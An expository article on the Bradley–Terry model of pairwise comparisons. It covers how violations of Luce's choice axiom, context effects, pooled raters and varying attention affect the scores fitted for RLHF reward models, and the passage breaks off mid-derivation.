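# What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when human comparisons violate independence of irrelevant alternatives

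## The Bradley–Terry model and the assumption behind it

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It assigns each item a single numerical score, and the gap between two items' scores determines how often people choose one over the other. Researchers have used it to rank chess players, wines, scientific journals and universities. Developers of language models now use it to turn human judgements about pairs of responses into a training signal.

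Let p(a,b) stand for the comparison probability of a over b, the long-run share of comparisons between the two in which people choose a. Under the model,

p(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where r(a) is the score of a. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Solving for the scores gives

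ln[p(a,b) / (1 − p(a,b))] = r(a) − r(b).

The left-hand side is the log odds of a over b, or ℓ(a,b) for short. Swapping the two items flips its sign.

An equivalent form uses positive strengths, s(a) = e^(r(a)), so that p(a,b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). Suppose three items have strengths 4, 2 and 1, which means scores of 1.386, 0.693 and 0. Under the model, people choose the first over the second in 4/6 of comparisons and the second over the third in 2/3, both 67%. They choose the first over the third in 4/5, or 80%. The 80% follows from the two 67% figures, because odds of 2 to 1 and 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1. The model is useful because it lets us infer the results for some pairs from others, but those inferences can be wrong.

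Adding 10 to all three scores would change none of these percentages, so the scores have no natural zero. As *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) points out, two people can therefore make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, an analyst can put two comparison studies on one scale only if the studies share at least one item.

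Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which is why some authors call it the "Bradley–Terry–Luce" model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects these and many other derivations. It also compares the model with Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve. In practice the two usually give very similar fits.

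### From comparisons to a reward

Analysts mostly run the model backwards, from choices to scores, by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable. With two items and 100 comparisons, of which a wins 60, the answer is r(a) − r(b) = ln(60/40) = 0.405. With many items the fit adjusts all the scores together to maximise the sum, over every recorded comparison, of

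ln σ(r(chosen item) − r(rejected item)).

The scores stay finite as long as no group of items wins every comparison against the rest.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning a language model after its initial training, contains this fit as its middle step. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, set out the usual sequence. Annotators first see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, typically a neural network, to give each response a score, using the sum above as the training objective. Finally they tune the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to maximise

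average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term penalizes departures from the starting model. KL divergence measures the average log-likelihood lost by predicting with one distribution when another is true, and β sets the penalty's weight.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward in this setting is a function of the prompt and the response together. It can therefore score responses that no annotator saw. The last step of the sequence uses only these scores, so if the annotators' choices did not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the policy trains on whatever compromise the fit produced.

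### Luce's choice axiom

Why should a single number per item be enough? Luce's answer concerns choices from sets of any size. Write P(a | S) for the probability that a person offered the set S picks a, and P(S | T) for the probability that a person offered a larger set T picks something in S. The choice axiom then requires, for every a in S,

P(a | T) = P(a | S) × P(S | T).

Choosing a from the large set has the same probability as first narrowing the field to S and then choosing a from S. Luce thought that complex decisions proceed in such stages. He accepted that the intermediate groupings could well affect the outcome of complicated choices, but argued that they should not affect the outcome of a simple two-stage decision.

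The Bradley–Terry formula follows in a few lines. Let T be the full collection, assume that every item has some chance of selection, and define the strength of each item as s(a) = P(a | T). Rearranging the axiom gives P(a | S) = P(a | T) / P(S | T), which is s(a) divided by the total strength of the items in S. When S contains only a and b, this becomes

p(a,b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)) = σ(ln s(a) − ln s(b)),

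which is the model, with r(a) = ln s(a).

The same formula makes the ratio of the probabilities of choosing a and b equal to s(a)/s(b) in every set that contains both, so the axiom forbids other options from changing it. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they must still do so when the menu also lists juice. In writing on choice models, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", or IIA, usually means this constant ratio.

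### A different condition with the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) for a requirement on rules that combine many people's preferences into one ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* states it, the social comparison of two alternatives must depend only on individual preferences between those two. Unlike Luce's IIA, which constrains how people choose, Arrow's constrains the rule that combines their preferences.

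Luce's IIA and Arrow's IIA can each fail without the other. If an extra option changes how often people pick tea over coffee, their choices violate Luce's IIA, but a committee that ranks tea against coffee by a majority vote on that pair alone still satisfies Arrow's. A Bradley–Terry fit does not satisfy Arrow's IIA in general, because it adjusts all the scores together, so comparisons between b and c can change a's score relative to b's. If some set of scores matches the comparison probabilities exactly, the fit finds those scores with enough data and ranks a above b precisely when people choose a over b more than half the time. When no set of scores matches, comparisons of other pairs can affect the order of a and b.

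The literature has sometimes conflated the two conditions, partly because Luce described his axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. Ray's 1973 survey of IIA conditions, however, placed Luce's in "a different category altogether". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) later proved a precise link between Luce's axiom and a principle from Arrow's work on individual choice, which says that removing options a person would not have chosen should leave the choice unchanged. When some options may have no chance of being chosen, Luce's axiom holds exactly when the options that people sometimes choose are the best ones under some consistent preference and the probabilities among those options obey the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The result supports Luce's claim about rational choosers, but it has no bearing on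 whether a fitting rule satisfies the condition in Arrow's theorem about collective rankings.

### What pairs can reveal

Luce's IIA compares choices across different sets of options, but a dataset of pairs contains only sets of two, so it can never show directly that a third option changed the ratio between the first two. Xu and colleagues give an example in which half of a population prefers dogs, half prefers cats, and the possible answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people who don't care which of two words they pick split evenly, every pair comes out at 50%, and equal scores fit the pairwise data perfectly. Under Luce's axiom, each word would then get a third of the choices when all three are offered. Realistically, "dog" would keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" would get a quarter each. This population violates the axiom, but no amount of pairwise data would reveal the violation.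 Xu and colleagues argue that text in general violates the axiom in this way, since almost any message has near-equivalents, although they also say the flaw is not pronounced when developers fit a reward model to ordinary pairs.

Pairs can, however, contradict one another. If Luce's axiom holds for a, b and c, then the odds of a over b are s(a)/s(b), the odds of b over c are s(b)/s(c), the odds of c over a are s(c)/s(a), and the three multiply to 1. Written out in probabilities, this is the product rule:

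p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

In words, three independent comparisons are as likely to produce the circle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" as the circle in the other direction. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a statement about log odds:

ℓ(a,b) + ℓ(b,c) + ℓ(c,a) = 0.

The left-hand side is the cycle sum of the loop a, b, c. A zero cycle sum is the product rule written on a different scale, so the sum is nonzero exactly when the rule fails. Luce's axiom then fails too, because no probabilities for the three-way choice could match all three pairwise probabilities.

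Real choices sometimes come close to the rule. Cattelan reports data from students in Vienna who compared six universities, two at a time, as places for a semester abroad. Excluding answers of no preference, London beat Paris 186 to 91, and Paris beat Milan 121 to 59. Those odds, 2.04 and 2.05, multiply to 4.19, so the model predicts that London beats Milan about 81% of the time. London actually won 221 to 56, or 80% of the time. The cycle sum is 0.06, well within the sampling error expected from counts of this size.

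### When scores exist

The product rule covers three items, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general criterion for larger collections. Each item is a point, and a line joins two points whenever people have compared those items. If the lines connect all the points, directly or through others, and no comparison probability is exactly 0 or 1, then scores that match every comparison probability exist if and only if the cycle sum is zero around every closed loop of lines.

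One direction is short. If matching scores exist, each log odds is a difference of scores, and around a loop the differences cancel:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

The same cancellation happens on a loop of any length.

Conversely, suppose that all cycle sums are zero. Let a reference item o have score 0, and define the score r(a) of any other item a as the sum of the log odds along a path of lines from a to o. This works only if every path from a to o gives the same total. If two paths gave different totals, going out along the first and back along the second would make a closed walk whose sum is the difference between the totals, because reversing a step flips its sign. Any closed walk breaks up into simple cycles and retraced steps that cancel, so at least one of those cycles would have a nonzero sum, which contradicts the assumption.

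The scores match the data because, for any compared pair a and b, one route from a to o goes to b and then follows b's path to o. Every route from a to o gives the same total, so r(a) = ℓ(a,b) + r(b), and therefore ℓ(a,b) = r(a) − r(b), as the model requires. Any other set of matching scores has the same difference along every line. Because the lines connect all the items, the two sets can differ only by an added constant.

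The criterion's strictness depends on which pairs people compared. If the lines form a tree, with no closed loops, some set of scores always fits the data exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. When people have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough, but there are many of them. A table of comparison probabilities for n items has n(n−1)/2 free entries, as Fang and colleagues point out, while the model has n − 1 free scores. For ten items, the table has 45 free entries and the model has 9 free scores, so the data must satisfy 36 independent constraints.

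*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives another condition under which data satisfy the Bradley–Terry model. If, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently, then there are Bradley–Terry scores that match the comparison probabilities. Each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. Conversely, whenever matching scores exist, some process that draws winners and losers independently would produce the same comparison probabilities. A developer can therefore create data that satisfy the model by drawing "good" responses from one generator and "bad" responses from another. The model would fit these data exactly, but the scores would describe the two generators, whether or not any person's preferences have the same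 structure.

### A violation with a clear favourite

The most familiar way to break the model is a circle of majorities, as in rock–paper–scissors. If most people choose a over b, most choose b over c and most choose c over a, then all three log odds around the loop are positive and cannot sum to zero. But the model can fail without any such circle. Xing gives an example which, with rounded numbers, looks like this:

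| Comparison | Share choosing the first item | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.405 |
| A over C | 60% | 0.405 |
| B over C | 88% | 1.992 |

The majorities are in perfect order. A beats both of the others and B beats C, so anyone asked to rank the three by majority vote would say A, B, C. Yet the cycle sum from A to B to C and back to A is

0.405 + 1.992 − 0.405 = 1.992.

On the probability scale, the two sides of the product rule are 0.60 × 0.88 × 0.40 = 0.211 and 0.40 × 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.029, a ratio of more than seven to one. Under the model, odds of 1.5 for A over B and 7.33 for B over C imply odds of 11 for A over C, so people should choose A over C about 92% of the time. They do so 60% of the time. Xing attributes this pattern to annotators finding the difference between B and C much easier to notice than the other two differences. No set of scores reproduces all three rows,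 but a fit still returns scores, and with equal numbers of comparisons per pair it places B above A.

Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve would not make the model fit the example. Any model in which the comparison probability rises with the difference in scores satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, A would have to beat C at least 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter, because it also requires the product rule. If A beat B 60% of the time, B beat C 60% and A beat C 65%, strong stochastic transitivity would hold, but the product rule would fail because it requires A to beat C 69% of the time. Data can therefore pass a check for circular majorities, or even for strong stochastic transitivity, when no Bradley–Terry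 scores can match them.

Violations also occur in real data. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, enough for 43 independent loops. The part of the log odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the vote-weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone creates some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which a Bradley–Terry model was true. The share averaged 2.5% in these datasets, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2%.

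That test detects a misfit, but it is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed shares, and a good part of that is probably noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence to a p-value of 0.06. The test also doesn't identify a cause, because the votes pool many visitors and prompts, and pooling can itself produce nonzero cycle sums.

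## How context effects enter pairwise comparisons

A context effect occurs when other options, the framing of a question or the pairing itself changes the choice between two items. Researchers demonstrated the best-known context effects by adding a third option, but similar mechanisms can operate in pairwise comparisons, where a person sees only two items. A dataset that combines many people's choices can also violate the Bradley–Terry model even if no individual's choices do.

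### What a third option can do

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a choice among a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener picks the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven recording and has no preference between the conductors. The three strengths are then 1.5, 1 and 1, so under Luce's axiom the listener should pick the Debussy 1.5/3.5, or 43%, of the time when all three are available. But a listener who chooses the composer first and the conductor second would still pick the Debussy 60% of the time. The extra Beethoven recording takes its share from the one it resembles, which is called the similarity effect. The example with "dog", "cat" and "feline" shows the same pattern.

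Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people choose by elimination. They pick a feature they want, discard every option without it, and repeat until one option remains. Near-duplicates share almost all their features, so they tend to survive or drop out together. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites experiments from the 1970s that found the similarity effect in both individual and pooled choices.

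Huber and colleagues' own experiment produced the opposite effect. They asked 153 business students to choose among options in six product categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option was described by two attributes. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, a $1.80 beer with a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the decoy because it costs the same and has a higher rating, but the second does not because it costs more. Across the six categories, such decoys raised the share of the option that dominated them by an average of 9.2 percentage points, although hardly anyone chose a decoy. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without decoys, the difference was only 3 points (56% with a decoy, 53% without). Huber and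 colleagues attributed this smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

This attraction effect violates regularity as well as Luce's axiom. Regularity is the much weaker condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Tversky's elimination theory also satisfies regularity, so it can't explain the result. One possible explanation is that the decoy widens the range of quality, which makes the 20-point gap between the original beers look smaller. Another is that the decoy and the beer that dominates it are the easiest pair to compare, and people who want a simple decision choose the better of those two.

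The effect also depends on how the options are presented. Later researchers found it with gambles played for real money, but it typically does not appear when people taste drinks or see photographs instead of reading numbers. Its size may therefore differ for chatbot answers.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, introduced the compromise effect. He gave 372 students sets of products that traded one attribute against another, such as calculators with more functions but a higher chance of needing repair. Students chose the calculator with 16 functions 26% of the time when it was at one end of the range and 48% of the time when it was in the middle. Across five product types, being in the middle raised a product's share of choices by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

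One of Simonson's problems is especially relevant to pairwise data because the students could choose between only two apartments. One was 11 miles away and in good condition, and the other was 6 miles away and in worse condition. Half of the students who read about only these two chose the nearer one. Among students who also read about an unavailable third apartment, one mile away and in even worse condition, 66% chose the apartment 6 miles away. A record of the choices alone would contain two comparison probabilities for the same pair, 50% and 66%, with no explanation for the difference.

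### The opponent as context

In a pairwise comparison, each item is the context for the other. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an opponent affects the result only through its score, but an opponent can also affect how easy the comparison is and which attributes stand out.

The extreme case is dominance, where B is better than C in every respect, so people always choose B and the log odds of B over C are infinite. If A is better than each of them in some ways and worse in others, its log odds against each are finite. Huber and colleagues point out that no one-dimensional scale can fit these log odds, because C would have to be infinitely far below B while both were a finite distance from A.

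In the three-item example, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. This looks like a milder version of the same structure. B could be a clear explanation of some topic, C the same explanation with a mistake, and A a worked example. Most readers who see B and C side by side will spot the mistake. Comparing A with either of them means weighing a worked example against an explanation, which people do less consistently.

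The idea that similar options are easier to compare goes back at least to Tversky and Russo (1969). *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) develops it into a theory in which options are easier to compare when they share features, for a given difference in value, and when one comes closer to dominating the other. The paper's complexity measures predict both errors and inconsistency in experimental data on choices between two options.

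A simple formula shows how similarity alone can break the Bradley–Terry model. Let the log odds equal the difference in value divided by a distance that measures how unlike the two items are:

ℓ(a,b) = [v(a) − v(b)] / d(a,b).

Suppose A, B and C have values of 11, 1 and 0. The distance is 24.7 between A and B, 24.6 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. People then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 61% and B over C 88%, almost exactly as in the example. A has by far the highest value, but it is so unlike the other two that its advantage hardly affects the choices. The cycle sum is 0.405 + 2.000 − 0.447 = 1.96.

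The formula cannot lower A's rate over C to 60%, because the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least a weighted average of the ratios for the other two pairs, so it must exceed the smaller of them whenever they differ. The three-item example only just satisfies a slightly looser condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) places this condition between strong stochastic transitivity and the requirement that majorities never form a cycle.

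An opponent can also change how much each attribute counts. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) starts from a model in which an option's value is the sum of its attributes. It then scales each attribute against the opponent's, so that an attribute worth x to one option and y to the other contributes x/(x + y) to the first. Suppose A has attributes 2 and 6, B has 6 and 2, and C, a poorer version of B, has 3 and 1. The scaled values are:

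| Comparison | First item's value | Second item's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2/8 + 6/8 = 1.000 | 6/8 + 2/8 = 1.000 | 0 |
| B against C | 6/9 + 2/3 = 1.333 | 3/9 + 1/3 = 0.667 | 0.667 |
| A against C | 2/5 + 6/7 = 1.257 | 3/5 + 1/7 = 0.743 | 0.514 |

Plain sums would give A and B 8 each and C 4, so A and B would lead C by the same amount. With scaling, A and B still tie, but B leads C by 0.667 and A leads C by 0.514. If the log odds equal these differences, the cycle sum is 0.667 − 0.514 ≈ 0.152, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

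### Pooling different raters

Even if every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, the combined data usually don't. Suppose half of the raters give X, Y and Z scores of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half toss a coin. Coin-tossers also fit the model, with equal scores for all three items. If every rater is equally likely to judge each pair, the results are:

| Comparison | Raters with scores 3, 0, −3 | Coin-tossers | All raters | Log odds for all raters |
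|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.726 | 0.976 |
| Y over Z | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.726 | 0.976 |
| X over Z | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.749 | 1.092 |

The cycle sum is zero within each group, but 0.976 + 0.976 − 1.092 = 0.86 for the two groups combined. The coin-tossers choose the worse item half the time however large the gap is, so the combined probability cannot exceed 75%. X over Y is already close to that ceiling, so doubling the gap for X over Z adds only two percentage points. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two rows would predict 88% for X over Z.

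Pooling comparisons averages probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model requires log odds to add up. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the fitted model. One example is the annotator's identity, since reward models usually learn from combined, anonymous data. Another is the criterion the annotator applied. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for instance, people judged which response was more helpful in some comparisons and which was less harmful in others. A single reward model trained on both parts has no input that distinguishes them.

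Hidden context can also come from a single person, as when someone's preferences depend on the day of the week. Hidden context doesn't always violate the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat random errors of judgement as hidden context, and they note that independent, normally distributed errors in the value of each item lead to Thurstone's model. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Problems arise from influences that affect several items or comparisons together, such as a rater's taste or carelessness.

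Differences in taste can produce the three-item example even if all the pairs are equally hard to compare. Suppose 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank it last, perhaps because some want worked examples and others don't. Within each group, 88% prefer B to C. If everyone follows their own ranking without error, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%, the same probabilities as before.

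### Attention that varies by pair

Xing puts variation between pairs into a single equation,

ℓ(a,b) = η(a,b) + β(a,b) × [R(a) − R(b)].

The log odds of a rater's choice equal η plus β times the difference in R between the two responses. R is the reward that the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how much attention the rater pays to the difference. The default η covers whatever pushes the choice one way regardless of reward, such as the order or format of the responses. When β is zero, raters' choices depend only on η and contain no information about which response is better, however many comparisons they make.

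The equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which information is costly and people acquire only as much as seems worthwhile. The log odds of a choice, given the evidence, equal a default plus the ratio of the payoff difference to the cost of information. Attention is therefore the inverse of that cost. The derivation applies to choices under one state of the evidence, not to the average over all the evidence a rater might have seen. Xing therefore adopts the equation as an assumption that the theory motivates but does not prove.

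In Xing's account of the three-item example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. With the rounded percentages, attention is about 0.41 for A against B, 0.20 for A against C and 1.99 for B against C. The reward gap between A and C is twice the gap between B and C, but attention is about a tenth as large.

Scores can still match the data exactly when the cycle sums are zero, and Xing identifies two cases in which they always are. In both, every pair gets the same attention β. If there is no default, the scores are βR, so the gaps between items are scaled by β but the order is correct. If the default for each pair is the difference between a number attached to each item, η(a,b) = b(a) − b(b), the scores are βR plus those numbers. A general preference for concise answers or familiar formats would have this form.

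When raters like a format for its own sake, a Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly and still rank the responses in the wrong order. Suppose one response is better by 1 unit of reward, raters' attention multiplies that difference by 0.5, and the other response's format adds 0.8 to its appeal. The log odds of choosing the better response are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so raters choose it 43% of the time. Summing the log odds around a cycle of comparisons won't detect this error, because a format's appeal adds to a response's score in the same way that reward does.

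When raters favour a response because of its position, randomising the order makes the comparison fair to both responses, but it also mixes two kinds of trial, and the mixture does not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three responses have scores 1 apart, and raters add 2 to the log odds of whichever response comes first. With the order randomised, raters would choose the better of two responses with adjacent scores 61% of the time, the average of 95% when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. Given 61% for each step, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they would choose the best over the worst 71% of the time, but they would actually do so 74% of the time.

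When attention differs across pairs, the cycle sums are generally nonzero. A perceptual experiment that Xing reanalysed gives direct evidence that attention differs between people. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gap. A one-step increase in the gap raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, though these slopes combine attention with effort and eyesight. At a fixed gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it. This resembles a default, but the looking may have followed the choice rather than caused it.

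When people judge different pairs, differences between the people appear as differences between the pairs. Suppose three items are one step apart, and the most sensitive participant judges the lower two while the least sensitive judges the other two pairs. The log odds are 0.45 for the top item over the middle one, 2.70 for the middle over the bottom, and 0.90 for the top over the bottom, which gives a cycle sum of 2.25. Both people agree on the order and spacing, so the violation comes entirely from who judged which pair. That experiment tested perception and did not measure how widely attention varies among people who judge chatbot answers.

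### How large the violations are

Researchers have argued for decades about whether individuals have intransitive preferences. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) demonstrated consistent, predictable intransitivities under specified experimental conditions. A simple rule can produce a cycle of preferences if the attribute that decides each choice depends on which options are paired. Suppose each gamble in a series has a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before. A person who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will choose each gamble over the next because its prize is bigger. But the difference in chance between the first gamble and the last is too large to ignore, so the same person chooses the last over the first because it is more likely to win.

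A circle of majorities is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because consistent rankings can also produce one. Suppose a third of people rank three items a, b, c, another third b, c, a and the rest c, a, b. Two-thirds choose a over b, two-thirds choose b over c and two-thirds choose c over a, although every individual is transitive. There is a limit to what such mixtures can do. No single ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so if every choice follows some consistent ranking,

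p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

Rates of 67% all round just meet this limit, and rates of 70% would break it.

The same ambiguity affects single individuals, whose preferences may change between trials. Counting circular triples does not resolve it, because their number need not rise with the distance from a transitive preference, as Okahara and colleagues note, citing Michel Regenwetter and others (2011) among other sources. They describe two existing explanations for intransitive data, a mixture of transitive orders and an effect of the particular match-up. Either one can make the cycle sums nonzero. A developer who wants to know whether scores can match a dataset therefore needs to know how large the cycle sums are, but doesn't have to decide whether people are irrational.

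The Chatbot Arena test gives an estimate for language models. Xing kept 15,001 of the original 57,477 votes, or about a quarter; 31% of the original votes were ties. The result was 4.2%, compared with 2.5% from noise (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the scores and the unrestricted win rates predict the votes, gave almost the same p-value (0.007).

Xing's rough correction for noise reduces the loss from 0.0034 to 0.0013 bits per comparison. For small misfits, the loss in natural-log units is about one-eighth of the mean squared error in log odds, so the corrected loss corresponds to a typical error of 0.085 in log odds. That is about two percentage points for an evenly matched pair, whereas the best-fitting scores in the three-item example are off by about 13 points on every pair. With about 200 votes per pair, sampling error in each win rate is around 3.5 points,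 so a two-point misfit is too small to see in most individual pairs. The largest cycle sum around any triangle was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triangles Xing examined, so the evidence for a misfit comes from the total over all loops.

The strength of the result depends on how the data are treated. The result held when Xing required 200 votes per pair (p = 0.008) and more weakly with 50 (p = 0.046). When Xing counted ties as half-wins and also included sparsely compared pairs, even the weak evidence at p = 0.06 disappeared. Counting ties this way pulls all the log odds towards zero, which could shrink a real effect. But a tie may also mean that the voter found the two answers equally good, in which case dropping it discards evidence. Xing's analysis also takes the platform's choice of pairs as given.

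Pooling votes across prompts also limits the result. Each item in the test is a whole language model, so if one model is better at programming and another at poetry, averaging over prompts could create the nonzero cycle sums without any variation in attention. Averaging can also hide violations, because context effects that favour a model on one prompt may count against it on another. A reward model scores individual responses to a prompt, without averaging over prompts. Measuring violations at that level would require many votes on each pair of responses to the same prompt, and enough pairs to form closed loops.

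## What the fit converges to when no score can match the data

When no scores can match the comparison probabilities, the scores from a Bradley–Terry fit still approach fixed values, called the limiting scores, as comparisons accumulate. The econometrician Halbert White described in 1982 how, more generally, maximum likelihood estimates from a false model still converge to a well-defined limit, though that limit may not be what the analyst set out to estimate. For the Bradley–Terry model, the limit can be described exactly.

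### The closest Bradley–Terry probabilities

Let w(a,b) be the comparison weight of a pair, meaning its share of all comparisons, so that the weights of all pairs add up to 1. For any set of scores, let q(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) be the fitted probability that people choose a over b. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood per comparison is

L(r) = Σ w(a,b) × { p(a,b) ln q(a,b) + [1 − p(a,b)] ln[1 − q(a,b)] },

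where the sum counts each pair once. For a single pair with true probability p and fitted probability q, the expression in braces equals −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

H(p) is the loss that remains for someone who knows the true probability, because individual choices are still uncertain. It doesn't depend on the scores. The log-likelihood is therefore

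L(r) = constant − Σ w(a,b) × KL(p(a,b) ‖ q(a,b)),

and the limiting scores are those that make the weighted average KL divergence as small as possible. Statisticians call this a KL projection: out of all the sets of probabilities that scores can produce, the fit picks the one closest to the truth, with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Pukdee and colleagues prove the result for data with prompts, where the average also runs over prompts.

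The smallest possible average KL divergence is zero only when some set of scores matches every comparison probability. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise that depends on the weight of each pair and on how the KL divergence penalizes errors. A pair that nobody compares has zero weight, so its true probability doesn't affect the scores. The KL divergence penalizes the same size of error much more near certainty than near 50%. Predicting 99% when the truth is 94% gives a divergence about 12 times as large as predicting 55% when the truth is 50%.

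### When the limiting scores exist

Xing proves that the limiting scores exist, and are unique up to an added constant, if the compared pairs connect all the items and every comparison probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each pair's contribution to L is a strictly concave function of the difference between the two scores, so L can't have two separate maxima. If the score difference between two compared items grew without limit, the fitted probability of one outcome would approach zero. Because that outcome would still keep occurring, L would fall without limit, so its maximum must be at finite scores.

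The scores stay finite even when some comparison probabilities are 0 or 1, as long as no group of items wins every comparison against the rest. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) credits this condition to a 1957 paper by Ford. Suppose people always choose B over C, but choose A over each of them 60% of the time. The condition holds because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B. With equal weight on each pair, the limiting scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, and the fitted probability of B over C is only 82%.

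When Ford's condition fails, the fitted probability for a pair of items depends on chains of wins. If a chain leads from a to b (a beat some item, which beat another, and so on to b) but no chain leads back, the fitted probability that a beats b is 1. If there is no chain in either direction, every probability fits equally well. Butler and Whelan recommend finding these cases first, removing the comparisons whose fitted outcome is certain, and then estimating the remaining scores as usual.

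A small dataset can fail the condition even though the limiting scores are finite. If people choose one item over another 95% of the time, ten comparisons have a 60% chance of all going the same way, and an analyst with only those two items would then get an infinite score difference. Analysts often prevent this by regularising, for example by subtracting a penalty c × Σ r(a)² from the average log-likelihood. The penalised fit always has a single, finite solution, with scores that average zero. If c stays fixed as the data grow, the limiting scores are closer together than they would be without the penalty. If c shrinks towards zero, as happens when the analyst uses a fixed prior distribution for the scores, the fit converges to the original limit whenever that limit exists.

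### Matching the number of wins

Because ln q(a,b) = r(a) − ln(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))), the log-likelihood also has the form

L(r) = Σ W(a) r(a) − Σ w(a,b) ln(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))),

where the first sum runs over items and the second over pairs. W(a) is the sum of w(a,b) p(a,b) over all of a's opponents, or in other words a's wins as a share of all comparisons. The comparison probabilities now appear only through these win totals. At the peak, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives one condition per item:

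W(a) = Σ w(a,b) q(a,b), summed over a's opponents b.

When every item has its own free score, each item's expected wins under the fit must equal its actual wins. Butler and Whelan credit this form of the equations to Fienberg (1979).

Once the weights are given, the win totals are the only information that the fit takes from the data. A simple fitting method described by Ford makes this visible. It repeatedly replaces each item's strength by

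W(a) / Σ [w(a,b) / (s(a) + s(b))],

with the sum again over a's opponents, and it converges to the maximum likelihood strengths whenever they are finite. An analyst could run it without knowing who beat whom, given only each item's number of wins and how often people compared each pair.

Consider the three-item example with 100 comparisons of each pair. A wins 60 times against B and 60 times against C, a total of 120. B wins 40 and 88, a total of 128, and C wins 40 and 12, a total of 52. Setting C's score to 0 leaves two equations:

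σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 1.20,

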